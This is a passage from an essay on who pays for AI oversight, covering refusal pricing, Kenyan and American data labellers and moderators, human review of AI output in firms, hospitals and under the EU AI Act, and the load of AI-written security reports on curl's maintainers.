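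A free allowance would avoid most of this. If Anthropic charged only after, say, the first 100 refusals a month, almost all honest customers would pay nothing, while someone sending a million attempts would still pay nearly the full $8,000. Attackers could spread their requests over many accounts, but identity checks would make that harder. Verified researchers could have a larger allowance. The allowance would cost Anthropic little, since 100 refusals of the drug company's size come to $4.80.

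## Moderators and data workers

Safety classifiers often learn from examples that people have labelled, so part of what developers spend on oversight pays for human work. Developers typically buy this work from contractors, who hire the workers. The workers may receive little of the money, and some say the job has damaged their health, a harm for which developers are not billed.

### What the workers do

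A *labeller* reads a passage or looks at an image and marks it as, for example, hate speech or sexual abuse. With enough of these labels, a classifier can learn to recognise similar material. A *rater* scores a chatbot's answers or writes the standards that others use to score them. A *reviewer* reads flagged conversations and decides whether the user broke the rules. A *red-teamer* tries to make a model produce something harmful and records what worked.

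The material data workers handle can be grim even when the product sounds harmless. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) reports that people have to sort and annotate thousands of examples before an AI system can learn to write an autopsy report.

Much data work has nothing to do with oversight. Someone who rates the tone of a chatbot's English lessons, for example, is helping to develop a product. Pay surveys usually cover both this kind of work and safety work, so they give only a rough idea of what people earn for safety work.

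### OpenAI's contracts with Sama

In November 2021 OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages of text to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company with staff in Kenya. Some described child sexual abuse, torture or suicide in graphic detail. Sama's workers labelled them for a detector that OpenAI later built into ChatGPT. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) is a TIME magazine investigation of the project, based on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviews with four of the workers.

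OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, at a rate of $12.50 an hour. Around three dozen people did the labelling. Most were junior staff on a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month, plus about $70 a month for handling explicit material and commission for speed and accuracy. They took home $1.32 to $1.44 an hour after tax, while the senior workers who checked their labels took home up to $2 an hour.

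Sama disputed parts of this account.

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32–$2.00 | $1.46–$3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150–250 | 70 |
| Counselling | Rare, and only in groups for some | Individual and group sessions, available at any time |

By the workers' figures, OpenAI paid 45 to 75 cents for each labelled passage, of which a junior worker took home 5 to 8 cents. By Sama's figures, OpenAI paid $1.61 and the lowest-paid worker took home 19 cents. Either way, the lowest-paid workers took home about an eighth or a ninth of OpenAI's rate. Sama had to cover taxes, benefits, offices and the pay of team leaders and quality staff from the rest, so not all of it was profit.

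All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a description of sexual abuse and called the experience torture. The workers found the counselling unhelpful and said that pressure to work faster made it hard to attend. OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It said it had understood that workers could have one-to-one counselling and refuse any task without penalty. Four interviews are too few to show how common the harm was, but OpenAI's understanding of the conditions differed from what some workers described.

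Sama cancelled the work in February 2022, eight months early. It said OpenAI had asked for illegal images in a separate pilot project. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never intended to collect images of child sexual abuse. The workers said their managers instead cited an earlier TIME story about Sama's moderation work for Facebook. Most of the labellers moved to other projects without the $70 bonus, and the others lost their jobs.

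### Did the work pay better than local alternatives?

Defenders of these contracts often say that they pay better than other local jobs. The labellers' reaction to the cancellation gives this argument some support. One worker recalled that when managers said they wanted to protect staff from the material, the staff answered that the job "was a way to provide for our families". They knew how unpleasant the work was and still preferred it to what followed the cancellation.

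Perrigo reports that the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour at the time. The junior labellers took home less than that, and so did the lowest-paid workers by Sama's own figures. Tax may explain some of the difference, since a legal minimum normally applies before tax. But over 21 nine-hour shifts a month, the basic salary came to about 90 cents an hour. The bonus for explicit material closed much of the gap between that and an ordinary office wage.

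Many people in Nairobi may earn less than the legal minimum or have no job, so the work could still have been the best option for some of them. Even if the job left them better off, they could have borne most of its harm. When workers have poor alternatives, a bad job can be worth taking, and an employer can pay little for it.

### Pay and job security since then

Kenyan data workers were still complaining about low pay in 2026. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes them as the "underpaid labor" behind AI training and moderation. It also reports on the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better conditions.

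Pay can be low in rich countries too. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America, a US union, and the advocacy group TechEquity, combines a survey of 160 American data workers with 15 interviews. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year. About a quarter of workers also spent more than eight hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% of all respondents said they were paid for such time. Eight unpaid hours a week would reduce a typical worker's effective hourly wage to $11.76.

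The survey is small, and the union wants to organise these workers, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole industry. The unpaid waiting is still a useful example of incidence. A developer that needs labels at short notice benefits from having people ready to start, but the workers aren't paid for the time they spend waiting.

Professionals can earn much more. Start-ups now pay white-collar workers to teach AI models how to do their jobs, work that The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) calls both a bonanza and bleak. Many who take this work have few better options. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists among them professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

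凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature, follows a writer it calls Katya, who answered an advertisement for work at $45 an hour or more. The advertisement led her to Mercor, a company that sells training data and says about 30,000 professionals use its platform each week. She was writing ideal chatbot answers and scoring standards, but the project stopped after two days and managers cancelled it a few days later. If she earned $45 an hour for two eight-hour days and nothing else that fortnight, she averaged $360 a week, less than the $435 that the typical worker in the union's survey earned. Mercor's client could change its plans without paying idle workers, and Katya lost the money she was counting on for a rental deposit.

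### What the work does to health

Most research on harm to health covers social media moderators, who see similar material and often work for the same kinds of contractor. Three studies from 2025 give the best idea of how common such harm is: *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues), *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco), and *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues).

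| Study | Participants | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues, international | 166 moderators, recruited mainly in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines | 26% had probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 48% probable depression, by questionnaire | No comparison group |
| Gauthier and colleagues, US | 19 moderators and 26 data labellers or technical support staff | Five moderators had probable PTSD by questionnaire, but only one by clinical interview | Very small |
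| Spence and DeMarco | 160 of about 200 moderators at one company | 24% had moderate to severe distress | One survey at one point in time |
| Savio and colleagues | 311 moderators at the contractor TaskUs | No significant rise in secondary traumatic stress, the stress of dealing with other people's trauma | No control group; 131 people left at the last stage |

The two PTSD results for the same 19 Americans are a reason to be careful with the questionnaires. A questionnaire adds up symptoms, while a trained interviewer checks them against the full criteria for a diagnosis. If the international figure of 26% overstates PTSD to the same degree, the true rate would be about 5%. A sample of 19 is far too small to support that correction, but 26% is probably too high for diagnosed PTSD.

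The interviews gave stronger evidence on depression. Three of the 19 moderators had a current mood disorder, compared with none of the 26 labellers and support staff. Eleven moderators had had major depression at some point, compared with seven in the other group, although some may have had it before they took the job. Harmful drinking, however, was more common among the labellers and support staff.

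It is also unclear how much the harm to moderators depends on the amount of distressing material they see. Spence and DeMarco found that people who saw it daily scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. But they asked about material that respondents *found* distressing, and someone already unwell may find more of it distressing. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link with hours of exposure, perhaps because most employers had limited those hours. Negative thoughts, stress and, for depression, a poor workplace culture were better predictors.

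The TaskUs study is the most reassuring, but the company's own staff wrote it. They compared average stress scores, on a scale from 10 to 50, for 311 people in their first three months with scores for the 131 who completed a survey after 11 to 16 months. The published averages imply that the 180 people missing from the last stage had started at about 21.8 and the other 131 at 20.2, so more stressed workers were somewhat less likely to be in the final figures. Among the 131, the average score rose by one point, which was not statistically significant. TaskUs screens applicants and gives moderators paid time for its resilience programme, so the result may not apply to contractors that do neither.

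Some moderators do well. At the company Spence and DeMarco studied, half of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support said their wellbeing had improved. But *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024), a case report by psychiatrists at a Barcelona hospital, describes a moderator with PTSD. Overall, moderators seem to have worse mental health than most people, but none of these studies can show how much of the difference is due to the job.

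### How far this applies to AI safety work

There is much less evidence on AI safety workers, and it consists mostly of workers' own accounts, such as those from Sama, and interviews with the people who design their tasks. The moderation studies probably apply best to people who label graphic material or review flagged conversations all day, since their exposure is nearly the same. They don't apply to most raters. In the US study by Gauthier and colleagues, data labellers who didn't expect distressing material were in the healthier comparison group. The moderation studies therefore don't show that a quarter of all AI data workers have PTSD symptoms because of their jobs.

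Even graphic work varies. The Sama labellers read text, while many moderators watch videos of real people being hurt, which may be worse. Red-teamers face a different risk. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) points out that they take on roles and create the disturbing content together with the model. Someone who spends the afternoon pretending to be an abuser may feel responsible for the result in a way that a moderator doesn't. The rates found among moderators could therefore be too high or too low for red-teamers.

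### Risks that workers can't see

In a well-functioning labour market, people demand extra pay for dangerous work, and that pay compensates them for the risk. Sama's $70 monthly bonus looks like this kind of payment. It came to $280 per worker over the roughly four months the project ran. If one worker in 20 developed a lasting illness, the bonuses would cover the group's losses only if each illness cost less than $5,600 in treatment, lost earnings and suffering.

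Nobody could have told the workers whether the real risk was one in 20 or one in 200. Workers who take a job believing the risk is small won't ask for much extra pay, so if the risk turns out to be large, they bear most of the loss.

Employers can make this worse by telling workers little about the task. For *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people who design AI safety tasks for online workers, 16 of them in industry. Some wrote explicit warnings, but others used only a keyword such as "toxicity" or a vague phrase about sensitive material. Two worried that detailed warnings or screening would shrink the pool of workers. A smaller pool would normally push pay up, so vague warnings keep labels cheap partly by hiding a reason for workers to ask for higher pay.

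Some designers had a better reason to be vague, because a warning can change how people respond and spoil the data. Others thought warnings improved the work by attracting people who were prepared for it. A worker who discovers what the task involves halfway through may not be able to leave freely. One designer told workers they could stop at any time but would lose their pay for the task.

### Employers with few rivals

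A contractor can also hold down pay for well-understood risks if its workers have few other job options. In an invented example, an hour of labelling is worth $4 to a contractor after its other costs. Nobody will work for $1 an hour, and each extra cent above that attracts the same number of additional workers. If no other employer offers such work, the contractor's most profitable wage is $2.50, halfway between $1 and $4. A higher wage would attract more workers, but the contractor would also have to pay it to everyone it already employs.

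Suppose the law requires counselling that costs the contractor 40 cents per hour worked. An hour of labelling is now worth $3.60 to the contractor, and the most profitable wage falls by 20 cents to $2.30, so the workers pay for half of the counselling. If many contractors competed for the same workers, the wage would start near $4.00 and fall by the full 40 cents. The workers would bear more of the new cost but still earn far more than $2.30, so their share of a new cost is a poor measure of how well an employer treats them.

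If a union agreement or a legal minimum fixed the wage at $2.50, the lone contractor itself would have to pay for the counselling. It would have no reason to employ fewer people, because each hour of work would still be worth more to the contractor than it cost.

Workers would lose less if they valued the counselling, but they might reasonably value it at less than it costs. Among the moderators Spence and DeMarco studied, those who used the company's service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma but were no less distressed than the others. Almost a third had at least some concern about confidentiality.

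These examples show how a lack of competition can shift costs to workers, but not how much employers compete for labellers in Nairobi. The gap between $12.50 and $1.32 doesn't measure that competition either, because it includes Sama's other costs. But the gap suggests that better pay would have cost OpenAI little. The contracts covered at most 16,000 hours of work, so another $1.32 an hour in take-home pay would have added about $21,000 to a $200,000 bill, before any extra tax. Because labelling is largely a fixed cost, low wages probably benefit the contractor or the developer's owners and do little to lower prices for users.

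### Illness after the contract ends

OpenAI paid Sama for each hour its staff worked. If a labeller becomes ill a year later, neither company automatically has to cover the costs. The worker loses income, relatives may provide care, and a public health system may pay for treatment.

Only 23% of the American workers in the union's survey had health insurance through their employer, and 25% relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. Red-teamers and moderators often work as contractors and may lack benefits that would pay for mental health care, according to *When Testing AI Tests Us*.

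The health studies can't show how large these later costs are, because neither was designed to follow people for years after they left the job. Gauthier and colleagues contacted their American participants again after three months, and the TaskUs surveys covered at most the first 16 months of employment.

Former moderators in Kenya are trying to make companies pay for some of this harm. Thirty of them are suing Meta, Facebook's owner, and Sama's Kenyan company for 3.6 billion shillings, or 120 million each, alleging trauma and exploitation (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). More than 100 former workers are seeking accountability over their conditions (Nabiswa, *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*). Meta was still under pressure over moderators' mental health in November 2026 (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure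 Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*). These cases concern social media, but ChatGPT workers have been part of the same campaign since at least 2023, when *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) described their demands.

Kenya's government also has reasons not to press companies too hard. Gathimba (2026) argues in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that it wants outsourcing jobs and has effectively taken Meta's side in a separate case about hate speech. A country that makes contractors pay more for their workers' health may lose the work to one that doesn't. But Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* that a Kenyan court has ruled that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements. A union could negotiate a fixed wage that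 stops a contractor from passing the cost of counselling on to workers.

### When AI takes over the moderating

Companies can also avoid these costs by employing fewer people. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reported in November that TikTok is replacing human moderators with AI and that some of those it fired are contesting the cuts. The company saves their wages, the moderators lose their income, and users bear the risk that the software makes worse decisions.

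Automation could spare people from seeing horrible material, but it may also concentrate that material on fewer of them. Suppose five moderators each check 1,000 items a day, including 50 graphic ones. If software clears 800 harmless items from each moderator's load, 1,000 items remain in total, and one moderator can check them all. That moderator sees 250 graphic items a day instead of 50, while the total number that people see stays the same.

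The remaining moderators would benefit only if the software also handled the graphic items, or at least blurred them. Qian and colleagues note that as routine labelling becomes automated, people increasingly get the complex and sensitive cases. A contractor that kept daily targets and pay the same would then be giving each remaining worker a more harmful job.

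## Human review in organisations that deploy AI

Much human review of AI happens outside the AI industry, in hospitals, offices and software teams. Employers decide how much their staff check and whether to give them extra time for it. Those decisions largely determine whether the employer pays for the checking, staff fit it into their existing workload, or clients receive the mistakes.

### Every output, a sample or flagged cases

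In the strictest arrangement, a person approves every output before anyone uses it. The cost rises in proportion to the number of outputs, and every client waits for the reviewer.

An organisation can instead check a random sample, such as one output in ten. This costs much less, but most errors get through. The main benefit is that the organisation learns how often the model is wrong and can decide whether to check more.

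In the third arrangement, people review only flagged cases. Software, or sometimes the client, flags the outputs most likely to be wrong.

A review pays for itself if it costs less than the losses it prevents:

cost of review < error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error

Suppose a reviewer who costs $60 an hour spends five minutes on each output, so each review costs $5. Suppose also that 2% of outputs contain a serious error, that the reviewer catches 80% of these errors, and that each missed error causes a loss of $500. A review then prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.8 × $500 = $8, which is $3 more than it costs.

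With the other numbers unchanged, the review costs more than it saves if the error rate falls below 1.25% or the reviewer catches fewer than half of the errors. A better model can therefore make it sensible to stop reviewing everything, even though clients will then receive some errors that a reviewer would have caught.

The table compares the arrangements, assuming that software can flag a tenth of the outputs at no cost and that this tenth contains 70% of the errors.

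| Arrangement | Review cost per output | Loss from remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Random tenth | $0.50 | $9.20 | $9.70 |
| Every output | $5.00 | $2.00 | $7.00 |
| Flagged tenth | $0.50 | $4.40 | $4.90 |

Reviewing only the flagged tenth of outputs has the lowest total cost, but it lets through more than twice as many errors as having someone approve every output. An employer that switches from approving every output to reviewing only flagged ones saves $4.50 per output, while losses from errors rise by $2.40. If its clients bear those losses, the employer keeps the whole saving and the clients are worse off.

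An employer also tends to count only the losses it bears. If $200 of each $500 loss falls on the employer and the rest on the client, reviewing every output saves the employer an average of only $3.20 per output and costs $5. The employer would still save money by reviewing the flagged outputs, because one in seven of them is wrong.

### Code review at a company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44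 in April 2026.

The total number of pull requests grew even faster, to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The company coped mostly by having software do more of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
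| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

Because the total number of pull requests roughly tripled, these percentages imply that the number no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The number with a written human comment rose by about two thirds, but the number of reviewers also rose. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but it seems unlikely that reviewers read twice as much code as closely as before.

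The company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. Five minutes of human review for each pull request, at $60 an hour, would have added about a quarter to that cost. The company could probably have afforded more review, but it would have had to take engineers away from producing pull requests, for which it had set a target.

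Staff may have done some of the reviewing in their own time. The average developer was active on about one more day a month, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. Salaried engineers often get no extra pay for such hours. However, these figures cover all recorded work on code, and people who submit more pull requests leave more timestamps, so the figures are only weak evidence that reviewing spread into evenings and weekends.

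Pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than the same author's other pull requests of similar size in the same month.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, which suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse. But He and colleagues point out that this measure misses untraced defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. These problems could still affect the company's customers later. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new code repositories, where the gains were largest, so other companies may see a smaller increase in output and less strain on their reviewers.

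### Mammograms with one reader instead of two

The best evidence that AI can reduce human review without making it worse comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In a randomised trial, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, reported interim results for about 80,000 women. Radiologists made 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44.3% fewer than the 83,231 in the standard double-reading group. They found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without it, and the rate of false alarms was the same.

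*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results for about 106,000 women. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance.

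The risk scores directed the radiologists' attention very well. The 7% of women with a score of 10 had 208 of the 244 cancers in the interim results. Among women with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists had to read about 5,000 examinations to find one cancer. At one Swedish hospital's cost of €2.70 a reading, that is about €13,500 per cancer found. For scores of 8 and 9, the cost per cancer was about €570.

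The women screened benefited most clearly, because AI-supported screening found more cancers without more false alarms. Radiologists had less reading to do, although the trial didn't measure how much time they saved. Lång and colleagues calculated that one radiologist would have needed 4.6 fewer months to do the AI group's reading, assuming 50 examinations an hour.

It is less clear that the health service saved money. Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025), in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, modelled the approach of Linköping University Hospital, which keeps two readers for the riskiest 30% of examinations. The hospital avoids 0.7 readings per examination, which saves about €1.90, but the AI licence also costs €1.90. For 1,000 women screened every two years from age 40 to 74, the hospital would save €20,703 on human reading and pay €20,840 for the licence,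 so its saving on radiologists goes to the software company. If it kept two readers only for examinations scored 10, as in the trial, it would save about €5,400 on screening per 1,000 women.

The model shows a much larger saving of about €59,000 per 1,000 women, because cancers found early are cheaper to treat. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because Lyth and colleagues assumed that AI would roughly halve the number of interval cancers, and the full trial results, published later, show a fall of only 12%.

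The study also tested a version in which no human reads the low-risk examinations and one radiologist reads the rest. Per 1,000 women, this saved the health service about €30,000 more on screening than the Linköping approach, but roughly halved the health benefit, from 10.8 extra years of healthy life to 5.2. Patients would lose about one healthy year for every €5,300 saved. The study elsewhere treats €50,000 as an acceptable price for gaining a healthy year, so by that measure the health service would save money while its patients lost health worth about nine times as much.

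Even a large cut in reading may free only a little of a radiologist's time. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) estimated in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* that replacing one of the two readers with AI throughout Norway would save 3.3 years of full-time work annually. Reading takes up 9% of radiologists' working time at Norwegian breast centres, so their total workload would fall by 4.5%.

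That saving would disappear if AI led radiologists to call many more women back for further tests. An increase in the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5% would add about 4.6 years of work. In the Swedish trial, however, recalls rose only from 2.0% to 2.2%, and in Denmark they fell by 20.5% after AI was introduced, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*.

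Hospitals also have to budget for overseeing the software. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*, a British study, puts the licence at £2.02 per screening and adds £3.89, about two thirds of the total, for computer systems, governance and the staff time needed to introduce and oversee the AI.

### Consultants and drug companies

In July 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm gave the government a report that cited nonexistent academic papers and included an invented quotation from a court judgment, according to Paoli (2025). The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had commissioned the report to examine a system for enforcing welfare payment rules.

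The people who found the report's errors had not been hired to check it by Deloitte or the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. An academic who studies welfare contacted a journalist, who then contacted the department. Emails the department released show a senior official asking Deloitte for an explanation by the end of the day. In late August the journalist sent the department a further list of faulty case citations, which its staff also passed on to Deloitte.

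Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. In its letter of apology, the firm accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). It didn't say whether staff lacked the time to check the report or had time but didn't check it.

Checking the references would almost certainly have been worthwhile. If the report had 150 references and a consultant charging A$300 an hour spent five minutes on each, the check would have cost A$3,750. A check with an 80% chance of catching the problem would have paid for itself even if the risk of such a refund was only 5%. Deloitte saved a small amount on review and then lost far more. The client still paid more than three quarters of the price, and its staff had to deal with the consequences.

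Drug companies are an example of employers that clearly expect to pay for review. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) describes AutoIND, a system that drafts parts of the applications companies file before they test a new drug on people. AutoIND reduced drafting time by about 97%, but human experts still had to make sure the document was complete, correct its terminology and decide what to emphasise.

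The 97% reduction applies only to the first draft. Suppose a document used to take 100 hours to draft and 40 to revise. If the AI draft takes three hours but needs 60 hours of revision, the total falls from 140 hours to 63, or by 55%. A manager who cut the schedule by 97% would leave the experts about four hours for 63 hours of work. They would have to do the rest in their own time or submit a worse application.

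### Who must oversee what under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act limits how far organisations can cut human review of *high-risk* systems, such as those that rank job applicants. It divides the work between the *provider*, usually the system's developer, and the deployer.

Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, support them, and monitor how the system performs. This division goes back to the 2021 impact assessment, in which the European Commission assigned the main technical requirements and the checks before sale to providers, and human oversight, monitoring and a small amount of documentation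 to "users", the proposal's name for deployers.

Much of the provider's cost is fixed because it designs the controls once for all its customers, while the deployer has to pay for staff time as long as it uses the system. The Act generally doesn't say how long a person must spend on each decision, so deployers have some room to choose between having staff approve every decision and having them handle only flagged cases.

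These duties don't apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them, and Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists the human-oversight article among those affected by the proposal. There are two new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit, education, law enforcement and border control. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).
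- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, lifts and vehicles. The European Commission had planned for all the rules to apply by 2 August 2027.

The law firm Cobalt explains that the technical standards and assessment systems companies need for compliance aren't ready. In the meantime, providers and deployers can put off the expense. If a system wrongly rejects a job applicant in 2027, the applicant may not have the protection of human oversight, though other laws or the employer's own policies may still provide some protection.

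### What compliance might cost

Many of the published estimates derive from the European Commission's 2021 *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. It assumes that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop and that an hour of a company's own labour costs €32. DataGuidance summarises the result as about €30,000 a year per system, or 17% of the investment. SQ Magazine's breakdown attributes €7,764 of this to human oversight.

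At €32 an hour, €7,764 pays for about 243 hours of work a year, or roughly an hour per working day. That is enough for about 2,900 five-minute reviews. An employer that used AI to rank 20,000 job applications a year could have a person check only about one in seven for that sum. The estimate therefore fits checking a sample or flagged cases much better than approving every output. Most experts at a workshop held for the study also considered €32 too low for people who work on AI, and the same sum would cover fewer reviews at a higher wage.

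The European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* gives figures that separate the two parties better.

| Cost per high-risk system | Amount | Paid at first by |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements | €6,000–7,000 once | Provider |
| Verifying compliance | €3,000–7,500 once | Provider |
| Staff time for human oversight | €5,000–8,000 a year | Deployer |

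On these figures, a single deployer would spend more than the provider within about three years. The difference grows with the number of customers. If 50 employers use the same recruitment software, together they spend €250,000 to €400,000 a year on oversight, while the provider spends at most €14,500 once. The provider could reduce the employers' total by making its system easier to oversee, but it would gain only if they were willing to pay more for the system.

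Some systems also need certification by an outside body. The 2021 study estimates that this costs €23,000 per system: €4,800 for 150 hours of paperwork and €18,200 for the assessor's work. It predicts that the assessor will pass on the €18,200 to the company in full.

The European Commission study's estimate for the whole EU is €347 million to €726 million in 2025. This assumes that 10% of AI systems are high-risk and that companies would have done over a third of the work anyway. If it counted all AI systems, the total would be ten times as high. CEPS (2021), a think tank that worked on the study, criticised an industry paper for using the version of the estimate that covers all AI systems and does not subtract the work companies would have done anyway.

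Industry estimates can be far higher. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion piece, cites a German AI Association estimate of €300,000 a year, including €100,000 for personnel. The association represents companies that would have to pay, so it has a reason to choose pessimistic assumptions, but it also had four more years than the Commission's researchers to learn what the Act would require.

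None of these totals can show who ends up worse off. *The AI Act* (2022), a paper by the consultancy Intellera, notes that the official calculation of compliance costs treats providers and users alike. The UK government warned in its own study of AI regulation that adding up compliance costs does not show how much companies pass on to consumers.

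## Costs borne by outsiders, taxpayers and donors

Some outsiders have to check the output of AI systems that somebody else chose to use. Volunteers, who are often unpaid, reject false bug reports written by AI, and court clerks, whom taxpayers pay, look up citations in AI-written briefs and find that the cases don't exist. Taxpayers and donors also fund much of the independent testing of new models. In July 2026, two tests of AI models created work for people who weren't involved in the tests.

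### Security reports at curl

Journal reviewers and Wikipedia editors, most of them unpaid, do similar checking when people submit AI-written papers and articles. Some of the most detailed public counts come from curl, a free program for moving data across the internet. In *The pressure*, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, puts the number of installations at perhaps 30 billion, in phones, cars, televisions and printers. He works on the project full time, typically 50 hours a week. Companies that buy support contracts pay for some of the team's time, but many others use curl without paying.

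From April 2019 to the end of January 2026, curl paid rewards to people who found security flaws in its software. The programme led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out a little over $100,000, or about $1,150 for each. In the early years, more than 15% of reports were valid. That share fell below 5% in 2025, when reporters began sending in large amounts of AI-written junk. The team still had to investigate each report, which curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, says took a serious mental toll, so curl ended the rewards.

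Junk reports to curl largely disappeared, but other reports kept arriving. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that almost every report now involved AI and that 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024.

The table applies those percentages to an index in which 2024 equals 100 reports.

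| | 2024 | 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | About 225 | About 450 |
| Real vulnerabilities | About 15 | At most 11 | About 70 |
| Everything else | About 85 | At least 214 | About 380 |

The team now handles more reports that turn out not to be vulnerabilities than it did when junk reports were at their peak, although many of the current ones describe ordinary bugs worth fixing. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, counted seven reports in one week, one of which was a real vulnerability.

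Someone has to test each reported vulnerability and judge how serious it is. If the report is correct, they also write a fix and a public explanation. Suppose this takes an average of four hours at $60 an hour, or $240 a report. With 15.5% of reports correct, the curl project would spend about $1,550 of its team's time on each real vulnerability, more than the average reward used to be. At the 2025 rate of 5%, it would spend $4,800.

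Stenberg was soon spending almost all his working days on security reports, and his wife became worried about his hours. In *curl summer of bliss* (Stenberg, 2026), he announced that curl would take no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August, except from customers with support contracts. The break shifted some of the burden from the maintainers to curl's users, because any flaw someone found in July would stay open for longer. Afterwards, Stenberg didn't know whether attackers had gained from the break, but said he would be surprised if they had.

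A company worried about the break could have bought a support contract. Stenberg (2026) reports in *What the bliss taught us* that none did, and concludes that commercial users weren't worried. They may also have expected to get the fixes for free. When one customer pays to fix a flaw, every other user gets the same fix, so each company has a reason to let another one pay.

Maintainers from more than two dozen other projects, including Linux, Firefox and Python, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they had seen the same increase in good reports. The junk reports of 2025 were less widespread. Ruby, Node and Rails also offered rewards, but the number of reports they received stayed flat or fell slightly, so curl's experience that year was probably worse than average.

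### Would better oversight have spared curl?

A developer's safety classifier probably couldn't have stopped the junk vulnerability reports sent to curl. Looking for flaws in public code is legitimate work, and a request to do it looks the same whether the model's answer is right or wrong. A classifier strict enough to block these requests would also have blocked the researchers whose reports made curl safer.

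The user who sent a false report was best placed to stop it by testing the supposed flaw first, but had little reason to do so. If a report had a 3% chance of earning $1,150, it was worth about $34 to send, and AI could write it in minutes. Checking it cost curl $240 in the example above. Ending the rewards removed the financial incentive, but better models arrived at about the same time, so it is hard to know which did more to improve the reports.

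Some people suggested that curl charge a small fee for each report. Stenberg rejected the idea because international payments and refunds would create more work, and because a fee would put off some people with real findings.

Better oversight would do little to reduce the present load of reports, because most of them are useful. If developers stopped their models from finding these flaws, the flaws would still be in the code, and attackers could find them with other tools. The curl project doesn't have enough people to deal with correct reports. Stenberg would like more of the companies that use curl to pay for additional developers, but he doesn't expect them to.

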